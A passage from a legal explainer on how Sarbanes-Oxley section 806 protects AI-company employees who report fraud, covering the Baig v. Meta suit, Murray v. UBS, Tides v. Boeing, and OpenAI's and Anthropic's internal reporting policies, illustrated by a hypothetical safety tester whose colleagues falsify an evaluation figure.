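Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. He describes himself as its former head of security, but Meta says he was a software engineering manager with other security staff above him. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* describes his complaint. Baig says he discovered during a test with Meta's central security team that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could take it without leaving a trace. He also alleges that WhatsApp did not know exactly what data it held, that it had only ten engineers working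 on security, and that attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day.

By Baig's account, a supervisor told him he was performing badly three days after he first raised these problems. A supervisor later called a report that executives had requested "the worst doc I have seen in my life". In January 2024 Baig wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the central security team had falsified reports to hide its failings. Frank on Fraud (2025), a website about financial crime, adds that in June 2024 a senior engineer told him, "This company doesn't do anything for security unless forced by the FTC". Baig complained to the SEC that November.

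Meta told him in February 2025 that it was including him in a round of layoffs for poor performance. Frank on Fraud reports that Meta fired him on February 10, less than a month after he complained to OSHA, but CyberScoop dates the complaint to November and the firing to April 11.

Much of what Baig reported concerned privacy. Under a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection law, Meta had paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted stricter duties to protect user data. Breaking an FTC order is not one of the six listed violations, so Baig had to connect his reports to investors. He argued that he had reported breaches of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures and internal accounting controls, as well as securities fraud and wire fraud. The broad argument is reasonable, because if Meta was breaking the order, it risked another enormous penalty,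 and shareholders who did not know this might have paid too much for their shares. Baig says WhatsApp's head of public policy compared the danger to "Mudge to Twitter". Mudge is Peiter Zatko, a former Twitter security chief who told the Senate in 2022 about similar weaknesses there.

Meta denies retaliating. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, called the case "a familiar playbook" in which someone loses a job for poor performance and then makes distorted claims in public. One of Baig's lawyers, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, replied that Meta had chosen to "attack the messenger" when it could have fixed the problems.

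OSHA had already dismissed Baig's complaint in April 2025. In a letter of February 13, it had told him that his reports likely did not "qualify as objectively reasonable" and were likely not linked to his treatment, since Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance and behavior. OSHA found only that Baig had not alleged enough to support a claim, so a WhatsApp spokesman overstated the result when he said it cleared the company of wrongdoing. A federal court does not have to agree with OSHA.

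Baig sued Meta, Zuckerberg and four other executives in San Francisco on September 8, 2025. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler heard Meta's motion to dismiss on March 19, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026), and granted it four days later. She found that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) says he had also failed to plead facts about the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud. The judge also rejected his accounting theory, seeing no connection between his cybersecurity reports and internal accounting controls, according to Kim (2026) in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*.

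The judge was deciding whether Baig's complaint described protected activity, not whether WhatsApp was secure. She was probably right about accounting controls, which are meant to keep a company's money and financial records in order. The SolarWinds judge had also refused to read the term as covering cybersecurity. Her demand for facts about the elements of fraud is more debatable, because it is consistent with *Van Asdale* but not with *Sylvester*.

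The ARB decided Gloss's case three months later, and its decision could help Baig. He could make the same argument about FTC penalties that Gloss made about environmental fines, provided he had told his managers that Meta's filings or accounts misstated the risk. If he warned only that penalties might follow, his case is closer to Nielsen's.

Beeler allowed Baig to amend his complaint. By late October 2026 the complaint was in its fourth version, and Meta had asked the court to end the case permanently. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* says the company argues that the new version repeats theories the court has rejected. Meta also argues that Baig still has not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected activity.

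### Overstated AI revenue

False revenue fits section 806 more easily than any other concern. A company might record three years of a contract's revenue as one year's sales, which breaks the accounting principles that SEC rules require it to follow. It might also relabel ordinary cloud revenue as AI revenue because investors will pay more for a company with AI revenue. That can be a lie to shareholders even if the total is correct.

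Bob Luong worked for Super Micro, a listed company that makes servers for AI data centers. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes his allegations. He said the company had a history of recording revenue too early, and that he raised concerns about revenue with its chief financial officer in late 2020 and early 2021. He later made a formal internal complaint. Super Micro put him on leave in October 2022 and fired him in April 2023.

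The SEC had fined Super Micro $17.5 million in 2020 for recording revenue too early, so it is hard to call Luong's suspicion unreasonable. But much of the dispute was about his section 806 complaint, which his lawyers had faxed to California's state workplace safety agency instead of the federal OSHA. The company questioned whether the fax had ever arrived. The court refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, though Luong still has to prove his allegations.

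Some popular AI metrics are less strictly defined than revenue. Accounting rules do not define "annualized revenue", for example, which is often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. An employee who only thinks the measure flatters the company has a weak case, but one who knows that the month's sales included an invented customer has a strong one. A case is also weaker if the amount in question is small for the company, as it was in Beacom v. Oracle.

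### Training data used without permission

An engineer who reports that her company copied a million books without asking the publishers may be describing copyright infringement, but she is not describing fraud, since a company can copy a book without deceiving anybody. Scraping personal photographs may break privacy law, but it is not fraud for the same reason.

The way the company got the data could change this. If its staff posed as university researchers to obtain a database that the owner licenses only for academic use, they lied to get valuable property, which may be wire fraud. If the company falsely assures business customers that it has licensed all its training data, it may be defrauding them. It may also be misleading investors if it knows that a lawsuit will probably cost it billions and leaves the expected loss out of its accounts. In each of these cases, section 806 might protect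 a report about the deceit, but probably not one that mentions only the copying.

### How the wording of a report can decide a case

Karl Wirth was a senior vice president at Salesforce, a publicly traded business software company. In September 2022 Salesforce was about to announce at its annual conference that a product for handling customer data worked in "real time". On September 7 Wirth told a marketing colleague that the company was launching it "in a big way", although it would not work in real time for another nine months. Salesforce fired him two days later.

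Berkman (2026), in *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim*, reports that Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled against Wirth without a trial. Murphy held that a jury could find Wirth reasonably believed the announcement would defraud shareholders. But he also held that Wirth had not given Salesforce reason to suspect he was blowing the whistle, because his messages read like routine complaints about deadlines.

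A month earlier, a California judge had been more generous to a production engineer named Potyondy. Potyondy had told Pacific Coast Energy's chief financial officer that someone had intentionally falsified the company's well counts, and had told the chief executive that it was overstating its oil reserves. He admitted that he had never used words such as "fraudulent" and said he had avoided them to keep his job. The judge accepted that explanation and let the claim go to trial, according to the National Law Review's *SOX Whistleblower Claim Survives Summary Judgment Despite No Explicit Allegation of Fraud* (2026).

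The decisions conflict less than they appear to, because they addressed different questions. The judge in Potyondy's case considered what Potyondy believed, while Wirth lost on the question of what his employer knew. Potyondy had also said that someone deliberately falsified a number, which is clearly an accusation of dishonesty, while Wirth had said that a product was late. Even so, Wirth's case could have gone the other way, because he had described a large public announcement that he thought was untrue. Marsha Kazarosian, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, told Berkman that a jury should have decided whether Salesforce suspected what Wirth meant.

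Petrie could have written to her manager, "We should rerun the cyber tests before people rely on 2 percent." A judge might read that as a technical suggestion. She could also have written, "Someone deleted the worst runs, and the 2 percent figure is in Thursday's investor presentation." The second message contains no legal terms, but it identifies a false number, a deliberate act and the investors it will mislead.

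Legal terms do little for an employee's claim without such facts. Reyher described her clients' practices in nearly the words of the statute and still lost. Another lawyer in Berkman's article, Royston Delaney, says employees can protect themselves by speaking up explicitly. That seems too optimistic given the case of Baig, who told Meta's chief executive in writing that he had gone to the SEC.

### Whether the limit is too narrow

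Defenders of the fraud limit argue that Congress wanted insiders to expose frauds like Enron's when it passed the law in 2002. It sent their complaints to the SEC and the Labor Department, which have little expertise in dangers such as nerve agents. A judge can also check a false figure more easily than she can decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Employers also need some idea of which complaints are legally protected, and *Wirth* and *Potyondy* show that this is already hard to tell. On this view, separate laws should protect employees who report dangers. California passed one in 2025, SB 53, which protects some safety staff at developers of the most advanced models who report a catastrophic risk, without requiring them to show fraud.

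Critics object that section 806 makes an engineer's job depend on what her company tells investors. For example, two listed companies might have models with the same flaw, and managers at both might skip the test that would have found it. One company states in its annual report that it runs the test, while a lawyer at the other deleted that statement from the draft. An engineer who reports the missing test is probably protected at the first company and probably not at the second, though the public is in equal danger from both. She may never have read the annual report. The limit also gives a company another reason to say as little as possible about safety, since its staff can report any definite promise it breaks.

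In practice, the limit excludes fewer concerns than it seems to. The financial columnist Matt Levine often writes that "everything is securities fraud", because shareholders of a listed company tend to sue over any scandal that lowers the share price, arguing that the company should have told them earlier, as in the suit over Instagram and young people. An employee can often find a statement in a company filing that the problem casts doubt on. But Baig's case suggests that judges will not accept that connection if she first makes it after losing her job.

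The defenders better explain the purpose of section 806. The company that deleted the sentence has endangered the public, but it has not cheated its shareholders, because it never made them the promise. The critics are right, however, that the fraud limit is a bad way to decide which AI safety engineers to protect. A broader reading of "fraud" would not help much, because the engineer at that company would still have no false statement to report. She needs a law about dangerous AI, such as the bill that Grassley introduced in 2025.

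## Who must receive the report

An employee who reports a clear fraud can still lose if she tells the wrong person. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects a report to any of three audiences:

- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a person with supervisory authority over the employee, or someone else "working for the employer" who has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct"

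### Federal agencies, Congress and the courts

The agency must be federal, but it does not have to be the SEC. The FBI and the FTC both qualify, and the ARB has accepted a report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. California's attorney general and Britain's AI Security Institute do not qualify. A federal body that only does research may not qualify either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff test advanced AI models, describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, so an engineer who sends it evidence of fraud should also send that evidence to the SEC.

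The employee can report to any member of Congress, including one from another state. She can also report through someone else, such as a lawyer who passes her evidence to the SEC, because section 806 protects an employee who "causes" information to reach one of the listed recipients.

The statute covers testimony in a separate paragraph that does not mention the three audiences. Kshetrapal, a former vice president of the television company Dish Network, had reported invoices from a marketing agency that he thought were fraudulent. After he left, he testified under oath in a lawsuit between Dish and the agency. He alleged that a cricket channel then withdrew a job offer because someone at Dish objected to him. According to a U.S. Department of Labor digest, a New York judge let his claim go ahead in February 2015 and held that section 806 could protect testimony he gave as a former employee.

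### Why the third audience matters most

Most people who find something wrong at work tell someone at work. The government told the Supreme Court that about 80 percent of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, gives a similar figure of 75 percent for successful SEC cases in 2021 (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). It adds that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported internally.

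The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence against ever telling a manager than it looks. If most whistleblowers report inside the company first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. The SEC must also protect its informants' identities, so an employer often doesn't know that an employee has gone to the agency. Still, a law that did not cover internal reports would leave out most of the retaliation.

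Petrie's message to her manager would count even if the manager had ordered the false figure, since section 806 has no exception for a supervisor who is part of the fraud. A report to someone outside her chain of command would also count if that person has the authority to investigate. Andrea Brown, for example, reported to the head of human resources at Lockheed Martin.

### Digital Realty and the Dodd-Frank Act

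Paul Somers was a vice president from 2010 to 2014 at Digital Realty, a company that owns and develops data centers. He said the company fired him shortly after he told senior management about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC. He also did not file a complaint with the Labor Department within section 806's 180-day deadline, so he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act instead.

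In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee who had reported suspected securities violations only within his company could not sue for retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act. That act protects a "whistleblower", defined as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. Section 806 instead protects "an employee", and the people to whom the employee can report include supervisors.

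The government argued that requiring a report to the SEC made the Dodd-Frank Act arbitrary. Two companies could each fire an employee for the same internal complaint, and only one company would be liable under the Act, because its employee had also reported to the SEC without its managers knowing. Justice Ginsburg answered that Congress wrote Dodd-Frank to get people to "tell the SEC" and could sensibly reserve its benefits for those who did. Sarbanes-Oxley had a wider aim, which was to break a "corporate code of silence" that discouraged employees from reporting fraud even to their own managers.

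The benefits are considerable:

| | Section 806 | Dodd-Frank Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about the violation | Any of the three audiences | The SEC |
| Where the claim starts | OSHA | Federal court |
| Usual deadline | 180 days | Six years |
| Back pay | Actual loss, with interest | Twice the loss, with interest |
| Reward for a successful tip | None | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected |

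An employee of a covered company can be protected by both section 806 and the Dodd-Frank Act. If Petrie writes to her manager in the morning, files a report on the SEC's website that evening, and is later fired for the message, the Dodd-Frank Act protects her even if the company never learns of the filing. Justice Ginsburg gave nearly the same example. The employee must file with the SEC before she is fired.

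At a private lab, the same two reports would probably protect Petrie less. The Dodd-Frank Act covers an internal report only if another law, such as section 806, requires or protects it, and section 806 does not apply to a private lab. Petrie would then have to show that the lab punished her for going to the SEC, which is hard if the lab didn't know she had gone.

### Two auditors and a newspaper

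In January 2007, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides joined a group at Boeing that audited the company's computer controls for compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Both came to believe managers were pressing auditors to rate the controls "effective". They also objected that outside contractors were helping both design and audit the controls. They repeatedly complained to management.

That spring a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* began calling. Boeing's rules required staff to refer all press inquiries to its communications department, and at first neither man replied. In late May the reporter turned up at Neumann's home, and he talked to her. In July, after a performance review he thought unfair, Tides forwarded her work e-mails and internal documents. The paper published "Computer security faults put Boeing at risk" on July 17. Boeing had been monitoring both men's computers,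 and it fired them in the autumn for releasing company information.

The plaintiffs in *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (2011) argued that a newspaper story may eventually "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator. The Ninth Circuit called this a "boundless interpretation" because almost any disclosure to anyone might reach a regulator, which would make the list of recipients pointless. The court also compared section 806 with the law for federal employees, which protects "any disclosure" of wrongdoing and has been applied by courts to press leaks. It reasoned that Congress knew how to write a rule that broad and had not done so in section 806.

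The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, suggested that the separate paragraph on legal proceedings might protect a disclosure to the press. The court declined to consider this argument because the auditors had not raised it, so the question remains open. The argument seems unlikely to succeed, since a newspaper interview is not normally part of a proceeding.

Management was a permitted audience for the auditors' earlier complaints, and talking to the press did not change that. But the court held that talking to the press was a separate and lawful reason for Boeing to fire them.

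### Open letters, posts and interviews

Under *Tides*, which binds trial judges in California, section 806 does not protect the kind of public disclosures AI staff often make. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Section 806 would not have protected a signatory even at a covered company, because the letter went to the public. The letter also described risks that were not yet illegal, so it would have failed the fraud limit too.

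Section 806 does not protect a post on X, even if senators follow the account, or a podcast interview, even if the speaker sticks to facts. An open letter addressed to Congress is harder to classify. Section 806 protects sending it to a member of Congress if it describes one of the listed violations, but the company could still say that it fired the signatories for publishing the letter on a website the same day. They would be safer sending it privately and leaving publication to the member.

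*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. Researchers who press executives in private meet section 806's requirement about who receives the report, but those who press them through reporters do not.

European law is less strict about who receives the report. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's reporting policy, a worker in the EU may be protected for going to the media if the company or an authority failed to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent.

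### The unclear cases inside a company

Suppose Petrie posts her evidence in a company chat channel with 2,000 members. If her manager reads it, she has provided the information to a supervisor, and section 806 does not require her to do so privately. If nobody with authority sees the post, she has told only her colleagues. She can remove the doubt by naming her manager or a compliance officer in the post or, better, by sending one of them a direct message.

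A peer on the safety team usually doesn't count. The peer's job may be to find faults in models, but the statute refers to someone with authority to investigate misconduct by people. An internal auditor of equal rank probably does count, since finding misconduct is an auditor's job. If Petrie asks her peer to take the evidence to the head of safety, and the peer does so, she has caused it to reach a permitted recipient.

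The board's audit committee is a safe choice. In *Menendez v. Halliburton* (2011), the ARB upheld a finding that an accounting director had engaged in protected activity by complaining to Halliburton's audit committee and the SEC. *Company's Breach of Employee's Confidentiality* (Hamilton, 2011) reports that the ARB also treated the company's exposure of his identity as an adverse action. A complaint to a single director over dinner is less clearly protected, because directors do not obviously "work for" the company and one acting alone may have no power to investigate. Petrie should ask the director to forward her complaint to the committee.

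An internal hotline should qualify even when an outside firm answers it, because the firm passes the report to people at the company who can investigate. Anonymity is the main difficulty, because a company can hardly be punishing an employee for a report if it has no idea who made it. An employee who stays anonymous may later struggle to show that her managers knew or suspected it was her.

The hardest case is an outside evaluator to whom the company has given inside access, such as the METR staff at Anthropic. An engineer who reports a fraud to one of them has told someone who investigates, but probably not someone "working for the employer", because METR's independence makes it look like an outsider. Her argument would be much stronger if the company had formally told staff to bring concerns to the evaluator. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said that talking to METR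 was part of the job, but such a duty does not by itself add METR to the statute's list. Nobody seems to have litigated the point, so it is safer for an engineer to copy the message to her manager.

### Reporting that is part of the job

Petrie is paid to measure how often a model helps with cyberattacks. Her employer could argue that reporting that a result was false was part of her job, and that a whistleblower has to do more than that. A similar argument succeeded in 2006, when the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

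The defense that an employee was only doing her job by reporting a problem has mostly failed under section 806. Yang, the chief risk officer of the insurance group Navigators, said the company had fired her for repeatedly reporting poor risk controls. She alleged, among other things, that its assessment for the board had understated the risk by an amount equal to 60 percent of its assets. The company replied that reporting risks was "part and parcel of her job". In May 2014 a New York judge rejected that defense, following a 2010 decision about Morgan Stanley by the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board (ARB). The ARB took the same view in Gloss's case in 2026.

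The New York judge relied partly on deference to the ARB, and courts no longer owe it that deference. But section 806 protects "any lawful act" of reporting and has no exception for job duties. Such an exception would also be perverse, since it would exclude from protection the auditors, security staff and safety testers who are most likely to find a fraud.

A relevant job can even help an employee's claim. In February 2014 a judge in Puerto Rico considered a letter that Stewart, the principal accounting officer of Doral Financial, had sent to its audit committee. The judge thought someone responsible for the accuracy of the company's financial statements, as Stewart was, could plausibly have believed that a violation was coming.

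A concern raised in a routine report looks like ordinary work, as Wirth's messages did at Salesforce. So a tester who files forty reports of failed tests a month should put an accusation of fraud in a separate message.

### Copying confidential documents

Matthew Vannoy ran the corporate credit card program at Celanese, a chemical company. He had complained about millions of dollars in undocumented employee expenses and had rejected forms submitted by the chief executive. In June 2007 he sent the IRS a disclosure under its reward program. According to the US Department of Labor's decision in the case, the disclosure included 33 documents with proprietary and confidential information.

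Section 806 protects only a "lawful act", and Celanese treated the copying as theft. According to Ellis and Weimer, lawyers at Littler, the ARB held in September 2011 that taking such material may be protected, depending on the circumstances, and sent the case back for a hearing. The Employment Law Group reports that a Labor Department judge ruled for Vannoy in July 2013, holding that the copying was neither unlawful nor a valid reason to fire him.

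Federal courts weigh the employee's reasons against the company's interest in secrecy. In a 2008 discrimination case, the Sixth Circuit listed what a judge should consider:

- how the employee got the documents
- whom she showed them to
- what they contained
- why she handed them over
- what the company's privacy policy covered
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

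The Ninth Circuit was stricter in 2011 with an employee who had copied about eleven gigabytes of a defense contractor's files for a suit over fraud on the government. The court said that even if the law excused some copying, she would have to show that taking these documents was reasonably necessary to her claim, and that taking so many without sorting them was not reasonably necessary.

Neither case arose under section 806, but a California judge would probably reason similarly. If Petrie copies the original test log and the published report and gives them to the SEC through a lawyer, she should be protected, because she came across both in her work and together they prove the lie. She would be in serious trouble if she downloaded the whole test archive, which includes working instructions for cyberattacks, to her own laptop. It is hard to imagine a fraud that she could prove only by copying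 a model's weights. Often she can tell the SEC which files exist and where the company keeps them.

A 2016 federal law also makes a person immune from trade secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

### Agreements that sign the rights away

AI companies commonly have staff sign confidentiality agreements, and sometimes promises not to criticize the company. No agreement can waive an employee's rights under section 806, so a covered company that fires an engineer for going to the SEC cannot defend the firing by citing her promise to keep quiet. She can still settle a dispute that has already begun, but the Labor Department must approve the settlement if the case is before it.

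Section 806's ban on forced arbitration covers only claims of retaliation under that section, which does not protect speaking to the public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting *Careless People*, the critical book she had published about the company. The ban does not cover a dispute over book publicity.

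The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the non-disparagement terms that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. In July 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's old agreements also made staff give up their federal rights to whistleblower compensation. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company was suppressing employees' ability to notify regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators.

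Section 806 was little help there, because OpenAI was private and whistleblower awards come from the Dodd-Frank Act. An SEC rule provides much of the missing protection, and it applies to private companies too. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements in which departing staff gave up their right to whistleblower awards.

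### What the companies themselves promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much broader than section 806 on what an employee may report. It forbids retaliation for raising any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers or society, even if the concern involves no fraud or breach of law. It covers contractors' staff and interns as well as employees. They can report to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line", and OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. The policy also allows reports to outside authorities without notice, including state agencies, which section 806 leaves out.

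Neither OpenAI's policy nor section 806 protects leaks to the press. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct and forbids taking documents outside its systems "unless protected by law". When it published the policy, OpenAI added that revealing trade secrets remains prohibited, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also committed to monitoring and reviewing how the policy works, and AIWI called it the first leading AI developer to do so publicly.

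A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is not one of the six listed violations. Now that Anthropic is a covered company, section 806 protects an engineer who reports a breach only if she reasonably believes it involves fraud or a broken SEC rule, perhaps because the company told investors in a filing that it follows the policy. Anthropic's document describes internal reports of noncompliance as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant.

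The most important difference between section 806 and a company's internal policy is whether an employee can enforce its protections. An employee with a section 806 claim can ask a judge for her job back and lost pay. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it says so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim it, and most American technology companies' contracts preserve employment at will. OpenAI threatens in its policy to discipline managers who retaliate, but the company decides whether they did, and AIWI found no provision for an appeal.

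The policies are still useful to someone with a section 806 claim, because a company that names the people who handle reports of misconduct will find it hard to argue later that those people had no authority to investigate. OpenAI's policy poses one small risk, because it states that its review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks a false safety figure is also a fraud should therefore report it to the compliance team as misconduct and send her manager a copy.

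## What an employee must prove, and how often claims succeed

Petrie could work for a covered company, report a real fraud to the right person, and still lose because her dismissal had another cause. Employers rarely admit to firing someone for a complaint, so these cases usually depend on indirect evidence such as dates, e-mails and old performance reviews. Congress divided the question of cause into two parts, one for each side to prove, and gave the employer the heavier burden of proof.

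### The two steps of proof

The employee must first prove that her protected activity was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in what the company did to her. Her report need not have been the main reason, and she doesn't have to disprove the reason the company gives. Petrie's manager may have been both unhappy with her work and annoyed by her message. Petrie meets her burden if she shows that the message probably helped bring about her dismissal.

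The company can then avoid liability only by proving with "clear and convincing evidence", meaning that it is highly probable, that it would have dismissed her even if she had never sent the message. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court said the question is whether the company would have kept an otherwise identical employee who had not made the report.

The company must show that it would have dismissed Petrie anyway, not just that it could have, since an employer can nearly always dismiss an at-will employee. Suppose she missed four deadlines last year. The company has a good defense if it has fired other engineers for missing that many, but a weak one if it only warned them.

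Most employees who claim retaliation have a harder task than those who bring claims under section 806. Under the main federal law on job discrimination, an employee must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Under section 806, the employer must prove that she would have lost it anyway, and must meet a higher standard of proof.

### A safety team cut in a reorganization

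Suppose a listed AI company has a safety team of eight, and Petrie sends her message about the false 2 percent figure on June 1. On June 22 the company announces a reorganization that closes the team. It moves five of the eight to other teams and dismisses three, including Petrie.

The three weeks between the message and the announcement support her claim, but the company's planning documents matter more. If a spreadsheet from May already listed her among the three, her report cannot be the reason she was chosen. If the May version showed her moving to another team and a version from mid-June showed her leaving, she has strong evidence of a link. Even if the vice president who approved the final list had never heard of her report, the company can still be liable if her manager knew of it and left her off the transfer list because of it.

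The company then has to prove that it would have closed the team anyway and that it would have dismissed Petrie rather than moved her. Board minutes from April about the budget may prove the first point, but not the second. If the company dismissed the three people with the lowest ratings, and those ratings were older than her message, it will probably win. If she was rated second out of eight in the spring and her manager lowered the rating in June, it will probably lose.

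Her case is harder if the company closes the team and dismisses all eight. She would have to show that her report helped cause the closure, and companies seldom close a team to get rid of one critic. Even if this one did, her seven colleagues probably have no claim, because section 806 protects an employee for a lawful act "done by the employee", and they reported nothing.

The usual 180-day deadline for complaining to OSHA applies, and an arbitration clause in her contract cannot keep her section 806 claim out of court. But she should see a lawyer before accepting severance pay, because companies usually offer it in return for a release of legal claims.

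### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage bonds for clients of the Swiss bank UBS. SEC rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports in their favor. Schumacher told him to keep the trading desk happy.

In January Schumacher suggested to his own boss that UBS should either fire Murray or move him to the trading desk, where he would not have to be objective. Two days later Murray reported that the pressure was getting worse. The trading desk would not take him, and UBS fired him on February 6, 2012, although Schumacher had recently given him a strong performance review. UBS said it had cut his job to save money, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). At trial, UBS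 denied that the traders had pressed him at all.

A Manhattan jury found for Murray in December 2017 and awarded him $903,300. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, called the case one of the closest she had ever observed.

In 2022 the Second Circuit set the verdict aside because Failla had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on February 8, 2024. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an employee may use evidence of hostility to prove that a report contributed to the employer's action, but does not need it. In section 806, "discriminate" means treating someone worse, whatever the motive. A separate requirement of hostility would also have undone the two-step test, which Congress had deliberately made easier for employees to meet than most tests. The Court said employers should not base such decisions even "a little bit" on whistleblowing.

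Employment Law Worldview describes the Court's example of a well-meant dismissal. Even if UBS had let Murray go because it thought he would be happier in a job without SEC duties, his report would still have contributed to his dismissal. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. After a safety researcher reports a fraud, her manager might move her off a major release "to take the pressure off her." If the move damages her career, his good intentions are no defense.

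Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, added that the ruling "does not read intent out of the statute". An employee must still show that the company treated her differently because of her report, but she need not show that anyone there wished her harm.

### Six words in a jury instruction

UBS also objected to the jury instructions, an argument the Supreme Court did not decide. Failla had told the jury that Murray's report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to end his employment. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three judges on a Second Circuit panel held that these words were too broad and set the verdict aside again.

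Judge Michael Park wrote that "tended to" might lead jurors to ask whether whistleblowing is the sort of thing that gets people fired, instead of whether it got Murray fired. The words "affect in any way" could also include effects that did not make his dismissal more likely. For example, a whistleblower's report might lead a company to ask its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing him, even though the report did not help cause the firing.

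Judge Myrna Pérez dissented. She thought no reasonable juror would read the instruction that way, since neither side had said anything at trial about whistleblowers in general. In her view, "in any way" properly covered indirect routes to a dismissal, such as moving an employee to a job the company is more likely to cut. She also pointed to a note the jurors had sent during deliberations, asking whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who contributed to it, perhaps just by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". Failla told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had affected the decision because of it.

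Pérez has the better argument about this jury, because its note shows that it was considering how UBS came to fire Murray. The majority replied that in such a close case it could not be sure the wording had made no difference. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that UBS no longer had to pay the award or $1.77 million of Murray's legal bills.

Murray went back to the Supreme Court and argued that eight other federal appeals courts had adopted the definition the Second Circuit rejected. The Second Circuit had answered that those courts were not writing jury instructions, and that only three of the cases he cited had interpreted section 806. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

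Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* records that a New York judge ordered a full retrial on February 19, 2026, fourteen years after UBS fired Murray. The judge dismissed the case on March 12 after the two sides agreed to settle.

Under the new rule, a jury may still use the employer's knowledge of a report, and a dismissal soon after it, to infer that the report helped to cause the dismissal. The Second Circuit pointed out that section 806, unlike a separate law for federal employees, does not make this evidence sufficient by itself. It therefore seems too pessimistic to argue, as Murray did according to the ABA Banking Journal, that the rule prevents employees from relying on such evidence.

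The Ninth Circuit has used the broader wording in a railroad case, so a California judge might well include it in jury instructions. Petrie's lawyer would be wise not to ask for it. Murray lost his verdict over those six words, and they probably gained him nothing, since the wording UBS had proposed, "caused or helped cause", is still an easy standard to meet.

### What a successful employee receives

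An employee who wins under section 806 is entitled to be made whole, with her old job, back pay with interest, and "special damages." Special damages cover her legal costs, and courts have also awarded them for distress and damage to reputation, such as the $75,000 Andrea Brown received from Lockheed Martin. Back pay is normally reduced by what the employee has earned elsewhere, so an engineer who quickly finds an equally good job may be owed little.

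Legal costs can exceed the rest of an employee's award. In 2020, Murray's lawyers won $1.77 million in fees and costs, almost twice what the jury gave him and about half of what they had asked for. Without the right to recover fees, few employees could afford to sue over a year's lost salary.

Section 806 does not allow punitive damages, but an employee in California can seek them by adding a claim under state law, as Sanford Wadler did against Bio-Rad.

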